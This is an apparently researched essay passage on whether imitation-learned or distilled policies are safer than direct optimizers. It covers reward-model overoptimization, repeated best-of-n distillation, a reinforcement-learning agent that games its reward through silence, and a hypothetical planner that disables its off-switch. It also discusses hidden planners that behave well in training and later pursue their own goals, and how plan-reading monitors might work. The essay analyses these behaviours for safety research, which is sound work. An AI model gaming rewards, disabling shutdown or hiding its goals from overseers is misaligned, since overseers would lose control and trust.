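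If the copy does plan, blocking one route may not be enough. The Sokoban mechanism that erases a blocked path and replaces it with another is a small example of the behaviour people fear from a machine working around a safeguard. It handles only walls and boxes, but it works on layouts the network has never seen. Turner's narrower reading of the power-seeking theorems, as results about agents that plan, could also apply to a copy that plans, and the bounds on copying would then describe only part of the danger.

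Engineers can also inspect a plan inside a network. Probes can read Leela's move after next, and Bush and colleagues changed their agent's behavior by editing its plan. A monitor might use such methods to stop a harmful sequence of actions before it begins. For now, the methods work best on short plans in games where researchers know the correct moves and can check the probes against them.

Leela's forgotten puzzles show why testing a network's outputs may not be enough. A tester who saw only its final moves would conclude that it couldn't solve these puzzles, but the solutions were present inside the network, and a fairly crude adjustment recovered most of them. If a copy of a dangerous planner behaved well for the same reason, because learned caution overrode what its look-ahead found, further training or a deliberate change could remove the caution and leave the look-ahead in place.

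## Flawed rewards and repeated rounds of search and imitation

The chess networks copied planners that had the right objective, since checkmate wins the game. When developers train language models to give responses that people like, the objective usually contains errors. People are too slow to judge every response during training, so developers ask them to pick the better response in many pairs and train a reward model to predict their picks. The reward model then judges responses in place of people, and its errors can lead an optimizer to extreme choices, as the faulty map did with the delivery firm's vans.

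The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the user receives the one that scores highest. Developers can amortize this direct method by training the model with reinforcement learning on the scores, which uses an objective-based loss, or with best-of-n distillation, in which the model learns to imitate the highest-scoring responses, as in behavioural cloning.

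### Overoptimization by search and by training

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a reward model can mislead an optimizer. In place of human judges, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This fall is known as overoptimization.

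Gao and colleagues plotted the scores against the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized model's responses have moved from the original model's. It is the average, over the optimized model's responses, of the logarithm of their new probability divided by their old one. With d as its square root, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

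where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and has lost all its gain at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and has lost its gain at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The other formula can't be right for very small d, where its slope is infinite.

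Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but worse beyond some length that doesn't appear in it. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing a high proxy score then partly selects for noise, so only half of any gain in the proxy is real, but the true score still goes up.

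Reinforcement learning has to move the model much further in KL divergence than best-of-n does for the same gain or the same damage, so it looks much weaker per unit of KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing the methods this way because a model can change in many ways that have nothing to do with reward. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak gold score.

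So moving the optimization into the parameters didn't protect the model from flaws in the reward. We can't easily conclude much more about amortization, because the trained policy wasn't a copy of best-of-n. It found its own responses over many updates, with no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model. Either this freedom or the amortization could explain the differences between the curves. A cleaner test would distil best-of-n at several values of n and compare the copies' gold scores with those of best-of-n.

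In 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger language model did not exploit the reward model more than a smaller one. Marino and colleagues, by contrast, found that a stronger policy optimizer exploited errors in its value estimates more. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. But the researchers tried only these two sizes, and they thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model. They thought their formulas might fail for models that can.

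### Distilling the winner

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, worked out the exact distribution that a distilled model should match. Let π(y) be the probability that the original model writes response y, and F(y) the share of its responses that score no higher than y. Best-of-n then returns y with probability

π(y) · F(y)^(n−1) · c(y)

where c(y) lies between 1 and n. The middle factor makes poor responses exponentially rarer as n grows. The last one corrects for duplicates among the samples, and for a good response that the model seldom writes it is close to n.

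A developer can pull a model towards this distribution in two ways. Training on the winners of best-of-n makes the model cover every response that might win, so it tends to spread its probability too widely. Penalizing the model's own responses when best-of-n would rarely return them may instead concentrate its probability on too few responses. Sessa and colleagues combined the two methods with equal weight. In a summarization task with n = 8, the combination came close to best-of-n by both measures.

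Google DeepMind used a version of this method to train its Gemma 1.1 models. In experiments on Gemma, it reached higher rewards than ordinary reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence. These rewards came from the reward model used in training, so they can't show where true quality would have begun to fall. Sessa and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough n will cause overoptimization.

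### How much optimization a reward model supports

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the useful amount of optimization depends on M, the number of comparisons behind the reward model. In their theory, the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If K is the permitted KL divergence and s is the fraction of all responses that could answer a given prompt, the average gain in true reward is at most

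σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2sM)})

Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this ceiling, and more data raises it only slowly. Increasing sM from a thousand to a million raises it by about 38 per cent.

The proof covers any policy whose only information about the rewards comes from the comparisons, however it computes its answers, so it covers amortized policies too. In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n with n up to 8,192. The peak gold reward rose roughly in line with √(ln M), although ln M fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. They got similar results by reweighting sampled responses as an ideal reinforcement-learning method would. They trained no policy, leaving that to future work, so the experiments don't cover amortized policies.

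Others have tried to repair best-of-n itself. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n exploits flaws in the reward, known as reward hacking, when n is large. The paper studies a softer version that developers can adjust between drawing an ordinary sample and picking the top-scoring one. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge responses by how often they win pairwise comparisons. They find that best-of-n is still vulnerable to reward hacking by this standard, and propose a variant that provably eliminates it.

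### The limit on one round

Ordinary best-of-n can make a given kind of harmful response at most n times as likely, however much the reward model overrates it. Suppose the original model writes such a response with probability p. Best-of-n can return one only if at least one of the n samples is of that kind, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and this is at most np. With n = 64 and p = one in a million, that probability is at most 0.000064.

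The KL divergence has a limit as well. Rank the original model's responses by score and let u be the share that a response beats. If there are no ties, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for an ordinary sample, and for the best of n its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the winners. Since ln u averages −1/n for them, this comes to

ln n − (n − 1)/n

or 3.17 for n = 64. Gao and colleagues treat the formula as exact, but when the model can repeat itself it is only an upper bound. A model that always writes the same response has a divergence of zero whatever n is.

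The limit on KL divergence is a much weaker safeguard than the limit of np. A policy could stay within 3.17 and still produce the one-in-a-million response 27 per cent of the time, if it changed little else. This matters for reinforcement learning, where developers often add a penalty for KL divergence. The ideal policy under such a penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

π(y) · exp(r(y)/b)

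where r is the score and b the strength of the penalty. If the reward model overrates the harmful responses by 14b and scores all others equally, the policy writes harmful responses 55 per cent of the time. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so the size of the error makes no difference. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this is one reason their method should resist reward hacking better than standard reinforcement learning.

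An exact copy of best-of-64 would stay within the limit of 0.000064, but an approximate copy might not. A distilled model could produce the harmful response once in a thousand prompts, about 16 times the limit. It could still differ from best-of-64 by less than 0.002 on either of the divergences that Sessa and colleagues minimize, so the difference would barely affect the training loss.

The same kind of limit is the basis of the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor designed as a safer alternative to an agent that maximizes. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a machine that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. *When to use quantilization* defines a quantilizer as an agent that ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from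 the top fraction q. If a harmful action has probability p in the base distribution, the quantilizer picks it with probability at most p/q, even if all its instances are in the top fraction. With q = 1/64, this is the same limit as for best-of-64. The same reasoning applies to costs. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* assumes an unknown cost that averages at most 1 under the base distribution, so a quantilizer's average cost is at most 1/q.

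Best-of-64 selects less strictly, returning a response from outside the top 1/64 about 36 per cent of the time. Both methods depend on the harm being rare to begin with. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect this when the base distribution comes from a human teacher. Teachers may forget to penalize some failures, but they should remember the mistakes they often make themselves, so the failures missing from the reward should be ones they seldom make.

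### What repetition does

After distilling best-of-n into a model, developers can apply best-of-n to the new model and distil again. If the first copy is exact, each of its responses is already the best of n, so the best of n such responses is the best of n². After k rounds the result is the same as best-of-nᵏ, and the limit on the harmful response becomes nᵏp. With n = 64 and p = one in a million:

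| Rounds | Equivalent n | Limit | Probability if the harmful response always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 64 | 0.000064 | 0.000064 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 0.0041 | 0.0041 |
| 3 | 262,144 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 16,777,216 | none | almost 1 |

Amortization makes this practical. The model would have to write 262,144 responses to every prompt to get the same result by direct search. With distillation, it writes 64 responses per training prompt in each of three rounds, and then one response to each prompt in use. The amortized policy can therefore be far more extreme than any direct optimizer its developers could practically run.

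Sessa and colleagues recommend repetition for this reason. Their practical algorithm repeatedly distils best-of-2, and 18 exact rounds would be equivalent to best-of-262,144. In the summarization task, the rewards from a single distillation with n = 4, 8 or 16 soon levelled off, while repeated distillation with n = 2 or 4 kept raising them. They see it as an advantage that developers no longer have to choose a large n in advance. But n also limits rare harmful responses, and with repetition that limit depends on when developers stop training.

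The safety argument in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* fails for repeated distillation because the data don't stay fixed. Each round produces the data for the next, and a negligible probability can become large in a few rounds.

### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

Game programs used the same loop before language models did. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The expert is a tree search and the apprentice is a neural network. The apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert chooses a move in each, and the researchers train a new apprentice on these choices. The new apprentice then guides the expert's search, which makes the expert stronger for the next round.

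They tested the parts on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. A network trained on 100,000 of the search's moves failed to predict its choice about 47 per cent of the time. After three more batches of 100,000, the network by itself won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. The network was much more useful as a guide to search. A search that used it beat the plain search in 97 per cent of games, whereas a plain search with twice as many simulations beat the original in only 56 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from combining search with what the network had learned from earlier searches, and repeated rounds build on that gain.

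The limit of nᵏp doesn't apply here, because tree search isn't confined to moves that the network is likely to suggest. On the small Hex board, 10,000 simulations are enough to try every possible first move more than 100 times. A move that the network gives a one-in-a-million probability can become the expert's choice in a single round if it does well in the simulations. Anthony and colleagues consider this a strength, since search can find good sequences far from those the apprentice usually plays. With a flawed objective, this kind of search would also remove the protection that sampling from the original model provides.

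AlphaZero follows the same pattern. At each position in self-play, a search guided by the network produces better move probabilities than the network does alone. Training moves the network towards those probabilities and also teaches it to predict the winner. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes AlphaZero and expert iteration as methods that improve the policy in each round by looking several steps ahead instead of one. The trained network can replace a great deal of search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish searched 70 million.

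Repeated rounds of search and imitation do no harm in AlphaZero because the rules of the game determine who wins. The network's estimates of positions can be wrong, and the search will exploit the errors, but a player who heads for overrated positions tends to lose. Those losses enter the next round's training data and correct the estimates. Errors in a reward model for language remain uncorrected unless people supply new judgements.

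### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version of the loop with no score, for tasks that people can't judge directly. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and passing these to copies of a model. The model then learns to predict the answers that the person and the copies produce together. With copies of the improved model, the person can answer harder questions. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person, though it probably doesn't go through the team's steps.

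The experiments used a fixed program in place of the person and covered five toy problems, such as finding the shortest distance between two points in a network. The method solved them and was at worst modestly slower than training on correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while training on correct answers needed tens of millions of answers. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether people can split realistic questions well enough.

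Sessa and colleagues link their repeated distillation to iterated amplification, but best-of-n selects whichever response the reward model scores highest, even if that score is a mistake. Iterated amplification has no reward model whose errors a search could exploit, because the goal is only implicit in how the person splits questions and combines answers.

Errors can still multiply. Suppose each question leads to five easier ones, and one bad answer among them spoils the result. If the model gives bad answers 0.1 per cent of the time, the team may give them 0.5 per cent of the time. After three rounds of exact imitation, the rate could reach 12.5 per cent. If the person notices nine in ten of the bad answers and repairs the damage, each round halves the rate, apart from new mistakes. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version with another safeguard,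 in which the person and the current model together inspect the model being trained whenever the target of imitation changes.

### When the limit is reached

After k rounds of best-of-n, a harmful response with original probability p reaches a probability close to nᵏp only if it outscores nearly everything else. A response that beats exactly 99 per cent of the original model's responses becomes 34 times as likely after one round of best-of-64, but has practically disappeared after two. Repetition therefore favours only the highest-scoring responses, and if the reward model is flawed, these may largely be the ones it overrates most.

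Each new model also has to learn the harmful response from the winners it imitates. In the example, there is a 53 per cent chance that 10,000 winners from the first round include no harmful response, and the next model might then learn nothing about it. It might instead learn a milder habit that scores well, such as flattery, and take it further than any of the winners did. The probability of a harmful response could then exceed the limit, which assumes exact copying. If imitation can add up to δ to the probability in each round, later searches multiply the earlier additions, and three rounds of best-of-64 can add as much as (64² + 64 + 1)δ. For δ = 0.0001 this is 0.42, which is more than the limit.

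Finally, the reward has to make the same mistake in every round. If developers collect fresh comparisons after each round and retrain the reward model, people have a chance to mark the harmful response down. In the worst case in the table, a sample of 10,000 responses would contain about 41 harmful ones after the second round. Checking that sample would reveal the problem before the third round made it common, if people recognized the responses as harmful.

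Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of retraining. If k rounds cover a total distance d and α and β stay constant, retraining adds βd ln k to the final gold score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated training with a simulated gold reward. Overoptimization decreased from round to round as the reward models improved but never disappeared completely, and the benefit began to level off after three rounds.

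The most robust approach in that study was to restart each round from the original model, although this left less room for optimization. For best-of-n, restarting would also stop the factors of n from multiplying. Each round would use a new reward model but choose among responses from the original model, so the probability of the harmful response would still be at most np.

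## The reply that learned maps stay close to their training data

Repeated rounds of search and imitation can move a policy far from its starting behaviour, but each round relies on a search to find new high-scoring responses. Some researchers argue that without the search, a learned map can't move far from the behaviour in its training data. If so, a copy might repeat its planner's dangerous behaviour in familiar situations, but it wouldn't develop new dangerous behaviour in unfamiliar ones. This claim, called conservative generalization, is the main reason for thinking that amortized policies are safer than the optimizers they approximate.

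### The case for the reply

Millidge argues that a direct optimizer with enough computing power can behave in ways that have nothing in common with its past behaviour. A chess program that optimizes directly needs only the rules and a very fast computer to play extremely well. A learned chess player must first be trained on millions of games, and its play in an unfamiliar position depends entirely on how its network generalizes from them. Millidge doubts that current networks can generalize accurately to situations arbitrarily far from their training data.

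More computing power may let a planner find stranger plans, but Millidge argues that it only makes an amortized policy fit its data more closely. If an ideal model of the data would assign almost no probability to unsafe actions, more computing power and better algorithms should make the policy safer. The main remaining risk is misgeneralization, where the network assigns dangerous behaviour more probability than the ideal model would.

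Millidge adds that generative models improve along smooth curves, called scaling laws, with sharply diminishing returns to data and computing power. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* concludes that sudden jumps in ability are less likely in amortized agents. Millidge also expects their behaviour in unfamiliar situations to be predictable in advance and to stay close to what they did before. People would have more control over such agents, because they can choose the data as well as the reward function. With an unlimited direct optimizer, they can choose only the reward function. Millidge allows that a network might contain a planner of its own, in which case people could overestimate its safety.

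Cohen and Hutter make a simpler argument in their November 2025 *AI Magazine* paper. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. Very few would accept everyone's death either, so an imitator that took total control and then let everyone die would be easy to distinguish from a person. But training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, and more advanced learners should get closer to that target. Cohen and Hutter therefore think that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from imitation has to show that every step towards it is plausible.

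Several of the stories Cohen and Hutter examine involve a planner hidden inside the imitator. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, has argued that a network able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. They reply that a planning routine only returns a plan for the goal, actions and world model it receives. When an imitator simulates someone planning to manufacture computers, it uses the routine to predict what that person would do next, and no part of the network carries out a better plan of its own.

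Cohen and Hutter also consider a hidden planner that behaves well during training to act on its own goal later. During training, its only useful action would be to approve the network's imitation of a human every time. A component that always gives the same answer can be replaced by a constant, so they expect training to gradually remove the planner. They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture. They also exclude systems that plan over the long term and that developers train to be as competent as possible. They think those systems pose a risk of extinction and want regulators to treat them separately.

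### Three meanings of "conservative"

Both arguments assume that a policy stays close to what it learned. This could mean that its outputs stay within the behaviour the demonstrator showed, that they drift towards an average of that behaviour, or that its errors have only small consequences. All three claims sound cautious and are easy to confuse, but none implies either of the others.

Suppose a warehouse robot learns from an operator who steers a metre to the left of obstacles half the time and a metre to the right the other half. The robot then meets an unfamiliar obstacle with an open stairwell to its left.

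| Robot's response | Did the operator ever do this? | Is it the operator's average? | Is it harmless here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a metre to the left | yes | no | no, the robot falls down the stairs |
| Drives straight ahead | no | yes | no, the robot hits the obstacle |
| Stops | no | no | yes |

A network that repeats demonstrated behaviour, or drifts to an average, is conservative in only one sense. Someone who shows that a network does either still has to show that this is harmless in the situations where people will use it.

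Whether a policy stays close to its training data also depends on how large a piece of behaviour is compared. Nearly every word a language model writes appears somewhere in its training data, but the whole document may not. Similarly, a policy could assemble a new and harmful plan entirely from familiar actions. Cohen and Hutter's argument requires the imitator's whole course of behaviour to resemble a human's, not just each keystroke.

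### Experiments with unfamiliar inputs

The best evidence for drift towards an average comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They trained image and text networks on eight datasets, using three different losses, and then tested them on unfamiliar inputs such as sketches instead of photographs, blurred faces, and reviews by other customers. They compared the outputs with the optimal constant solution, which is the best answer a network could give if it had to ignore its input:

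c∗ = argmin_c (1/N) Σ L(c, y_i)

Here y₁ to y_N are the correct answers in the training data and L is the loss. With squared error, c∗ is the average answer. For an ordinary classifier, c∗ assigns each class a probability equal to its share of the training data.

To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. A score of 0.5 means the classifier couldn't distinguish the two, and 1 means it distinguished them perfectly. As this score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to the constant solution. The trend was fairly consistent across the datasets, losses and types of network.

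Kang and colleagues also looked for the cause and found that the later layers of a trained network respond mainly to a few patterns common in its training inputs. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so the signal weakens from layer to layer until constants in the network dominate the output. These constants turned out to give roughly the optimal constant solution.

For an idealized kind of network, they prove that the signal from unfamiliar inputs can easily collapse in this way. The proof limits the size of the inputs, which seems important. In the basic version of this network, which has no constants, doubling every number in the input doubles the output. An input that is unfamiliar only because it is huge would therefore get an extreme answer, not an average one. The line x − 1/6 that we fitted to x² likewise keeps rising outside its training range.

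The experiments also had exceptions. When the researchers altered images of digits to fool a classifier, its outputs moved away from the constant solution. The outputs of networks that estimated people's ages from photographs moved towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but away from it when they contained speckled noise. The networks predicted higher ages for noisier faces, perhaps because they had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Kang and colleagues aren't sure why blur and noise have different effects.

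The exception for deliberately altered inputs is worrying when a learned map serves as an objective. Training a language model against a reward model is in effect a search for inputs that raise the reward model's output. We can't expect the reward model to default to a safe average on inputs selected this way.

### Whether the default is cautious

Even where networks do drift to an average, that average may not be cautious. Kang and colleagues tested this with a task in which a network could classify an image or abstain. It earned 1 point for the right class, lost 4 for a wrong one, and got 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class averages 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points. As images become less familiar, a network trained to predict the reward of each option therefore drifts towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstains more. A standard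 classifier drifts towards equal probabilities for the ten classes and never abstains, because "abstain" is never a correct label in its training data. Experiments on four datasets confirmed this pattern.

A policy trained by behavioural cloning is more like the standard classifier. If the planner it copies always acts, the average of its training actions doesn't include abstaining. This is an inference from Kang and colleagues' results, since they leave imitation learning to future work.

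The planner disables its off-switch in 30 per cent of 50-step episodes, or on 0.6 per cent of its steps. Suppose that in an unfamiliar setting a copy drifts all the way to the planner's average behaviour, choosing each action at random with the planner's overall frequencies. If the switch is within reach at every step, the copy will disable it in about 26 per cent of episodes. But if the harm required five different actions in a fixed order, each as rare as this one, the chance of performing the whole sequence from any given step would be below one in a hundred billion. So drifting to an average breaks up long plans, but it can leave single harmful actions almost as common as before.

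Later work on language models shows that the default depends on more than the overall average. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the questions the model knew least about had only B or C as their answers. On unfamiliar test questions, the version trained on the first dataset drifted towards an even split among all four letters, while the other drifted towards an even split between B and C.

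The trivia questions gave a similar result. When the researchers labelled unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. The same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions had no such effect. With reinforcement learning, the model's default response to unfamiliar questions depended on the reward. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options averaged −1.75. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when doing so lost no points.

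The default therefore comes largely from training examples on which the model could do no better than a blind guess. For a copy of a planner, these would presumably be the situations in which the planner's choices are hardest to predict. If the planner tends to act boldly in those situations, the copy will probably default to bold actions, even if most of its training data show routine behaviour. The results also suggest that developers can make the default more cautious by labelling such situations with an action such as stopping or asking for help.

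Other networks repeat a training example instead of drifting to an average. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a robot to pick up a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. They used a diffusion policy, which produces a sequence of movements by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. When they put the cup between two training positions, the robot repeated one of the two movements almost exactly instead of blending them. It also repeated a training movement when they moved the cup out of the main camera's view, and when they showed it pictures of a cat or a dog. In strange situations it usually repeated the same one or two sequences.

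So this policy stays within demonstrated behaviour at the level of whole movements. But He and colleagues don't claim that the movements suit the situation. Reaching for a cup that isn't there is harmless on an empty table, but it could injure someone in the way. On small datasets, He and colleagues matched the policy's performance with a lookup table that was about 300 times faster and could flag images too unlike the training images. They expect that policies trained on far more data may begin to generalize. Such policies might then lose this conservatism.

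### Objections about the data

A commenter on Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* objects that calling a system a model of a distribution doesn't make it any safer, because one can describe any behaviour that way. On this view, Millidge mistakes how current networks happen to generalize for a feature of amortization itself. The commenter adds that moving the problem to the data doesn't help much. If someone had a dataset showing exactly how to align a superintelligent machine, behavioural cloning would solve alignment, but nobody has one.

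Research on reinforcement learning supports the objection. The ideal result of training with a KL penalty is the original model's distribution reweighted by reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that training towards this result is a form of statistical inference, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) extends this account to rewards from automatic correctness checks, but notes that practical algorithms only approximate the penalized objective. So a system trained to maximize reward can also count as a model of a distribution, even if training has made a very rare response common.

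Another commenter replies that Millidge's claim does rule out a text predictor producing a working solution to alignment from data that contain none. This is a fair defence, but the conclusion follows from the content of the data and the assumption that the model fits them well, not from the general description of the model as a distribution.

The second assumption in Millidge's argument is that the data are safe, and they are not if a dangerous planner produced them. Scale then has the opposite effect, because more computing power makes the copy more faithful to the planner. One could try to remove the dangerous solutions first. A commenter asks whether this would be any easier than removing them from a planner's search. It probably would be, since a dataset stays fixed while people examine it, whereas a planner generates new candidates in every situation. But they still have to recognize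 a dangerous action when they see one. (In language models, harmful data on a narrow subject can also cause much broader misbehaviour, known as emergent misalignment.)

Removing examples has another drawback. If a filter catches 99 per cent of the cases in which the planner disables its off-switch, only 0.006 per cent of the remaining actions are of this kind. This is far below the 0.1 per cent error rate in our earlier example, so we can no longer use the error rate to judge whether the copy has learned the action. The filter also removes most examples of the situations in which the planner disabled the switch, so the copy's behaviour there depends on generalization, which the filter was supposed to make unimportant. Replacing the dangerous action with a safe one would avoid this problem, although someone would have to choose the replacement.

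Another objection concerns Millidge's use of scaling laws. These laws usually describe a model's average loss on data like its training data, with each situation x weighted by its probability p(x), so a situation with p(x) = 0 has no effect on the scaling curve. One commenter shares Millidge's intuition that larger models will misgeneralize less, but points out that nobody can list all the possible unfamiliar datasets, so it is hard to say how fast the improvement will be.

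Kang and colleagues found a regular trend outside the training distribution, which partly answers this objection. But the trend describes how close the outputs come to a constant and doesn't show how performance on unfamiliar inputs improves with scale. They also say they can't yet characterize which unfamiliar inputs will follow it. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, an example of goal misgeneralization, had done well throughout training, so its average training performance didn't reveal the problem.

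### What an ideal imitator can't rule out

Better imitation doesn't fully solve the problem of new situations. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines a theoretically ideal imitator that no real computer could run. It considers every model of the demonstrator that a computer program could express, gives a model whose program is l bits long an initial weight of 2^−l, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

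For any event E that has never happened before, every model of the demonstrator has a twin that behaves identically until E happens and then switches to a plan for maximizing some reward. If the twin's program is Δ bits longer, its initial weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. The two make the same predictions until E happens, so no data before then can change this ratio. When E does happen, the imitator must give the new plan at least a 2^−Δ share of its probability, even if the demonstrator would never follow it. For Δ = 20, this is about one in a million.

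On its own, an imitator like this would very rarely switch. It becomes dangerous when developers train an agent to maximize reward while limiting its KL divergence from the imitator. An agent that switches to the plan with certainty after E has a total divergence of at most Δ bits, which for Δ = 20 is about 14 nats. The agent incurs this divergence only once and can follow the plan from then on. In the theorem, Δ covers the code needed to specify the reward and recognize E, plus a search routine and one further number.

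A realistic Δ would surely be much larger than 20, but a limit on divergence can also be looser than it looks. If developers allow an average of 0.01 nats per token (a word or part of a word), an agent that writes 100,000 tokens may diverge by 1,000 nats in total, which would be enough for a program of about 1,400 bits. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

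More demonstrations help very little, because they make some events familiar but leave other simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

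One problem is that KL divergence isn't symmetrical. Suppose people never take a certain action but their imitator takes it 0.5 per cent of the time. Training minimizes the divergence from the people to the imitator, which is only 0.005 nats. A new policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but the divergence from the new policy to the people is infinite because the policy sometimes takes an action they never take. Being close to a good imitator therefore doesn't guarantee being close to the people it imitates.

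Limiting total variation distance would be worse than limiting KL divergence. With a limit of 0.05, an agent can move 5 per cent of its probability to whatever behaviour earns the most reward, even if the imitation is perfect and no human would behave that way. A KL limit at least excludes behaviour that has zero probability under the anchor.

### A teacher that says nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent based on Mixtral, a language model that had learned only to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. A second network rated how positive each of the student's replies was, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation was 256 tokens long and had a fixed total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats.

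The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and a silent exchange used so few tokens that many of these rewards fitted into one conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to establish the silence, and continuing it then took very little. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. A budget of 10 nats wasn't enough for all of this, but the agent still used almost all of it to move towards silence.

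GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the original model's conversations above those of the 20-nat agent in 89 per cent of comparisons, and above those of the 10-nat agent in 85 per cent. When the conversations were longer but the total budget was unchanged, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the smaller budget and rose for the larger one.

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make certain a behaviour that had a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. They conclude that the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from the model of it, as their theory predicts.

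The experiment shows that a policy can adopt a short, simple pattern while diverging little from the base model. But silence requires no planning, and the result doesn't show how much divergence a dangerous plan would require. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to test the theorem directly. They also say that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, whereas the theorem depends on reward-maximizing plans being simple to describe.

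These results are compatible with Cohen and Hutter's claim that pure imitators are safe. Cohen and colleagues say the strange behaviour is fairly unlikely when one samples directly from the imitator, but that the reinforcement-learning agent seeks it out.

They propose keeping the agent close to the cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed in 2021. For each action, that imitator uses the lowest probability that any of its leading models assigns. If the true demonstrator is among those models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is then within the same divergence of the demonstrator, and can't do anything the demonstrator would never do.

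The drawback is that the agent keeps asking for help, at rates whose cubes have a finite sum over all time. For example, a rate of 1/√t at step t would meet this condition. The agent would then ask about 200 times in its first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 times in its first million, so requests would become rare but never end. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical approximation for large networks. Cohen and colleagues suggest that combining several models might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible.

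### The cost of only imitating

Cohen and Hutter's argument covers only systems that imitate, and developers may want more than imitation. A system that imitates people is trained to match human performance, and it may copy what people do at a given stage more easily than how they learn. A scientist who spends a year on a problem ends up with knowledge that wasn't in anyone's earlier writing. A network with fixed parameters can use new information that fits into its input, but it is unclear whether this could replace a year of learning. Optimists expect better imitation methods to reproduce longer and longer stretches of human work, including the learning, while sceptics expect developers to add another form of training, such as reinforcement learning.

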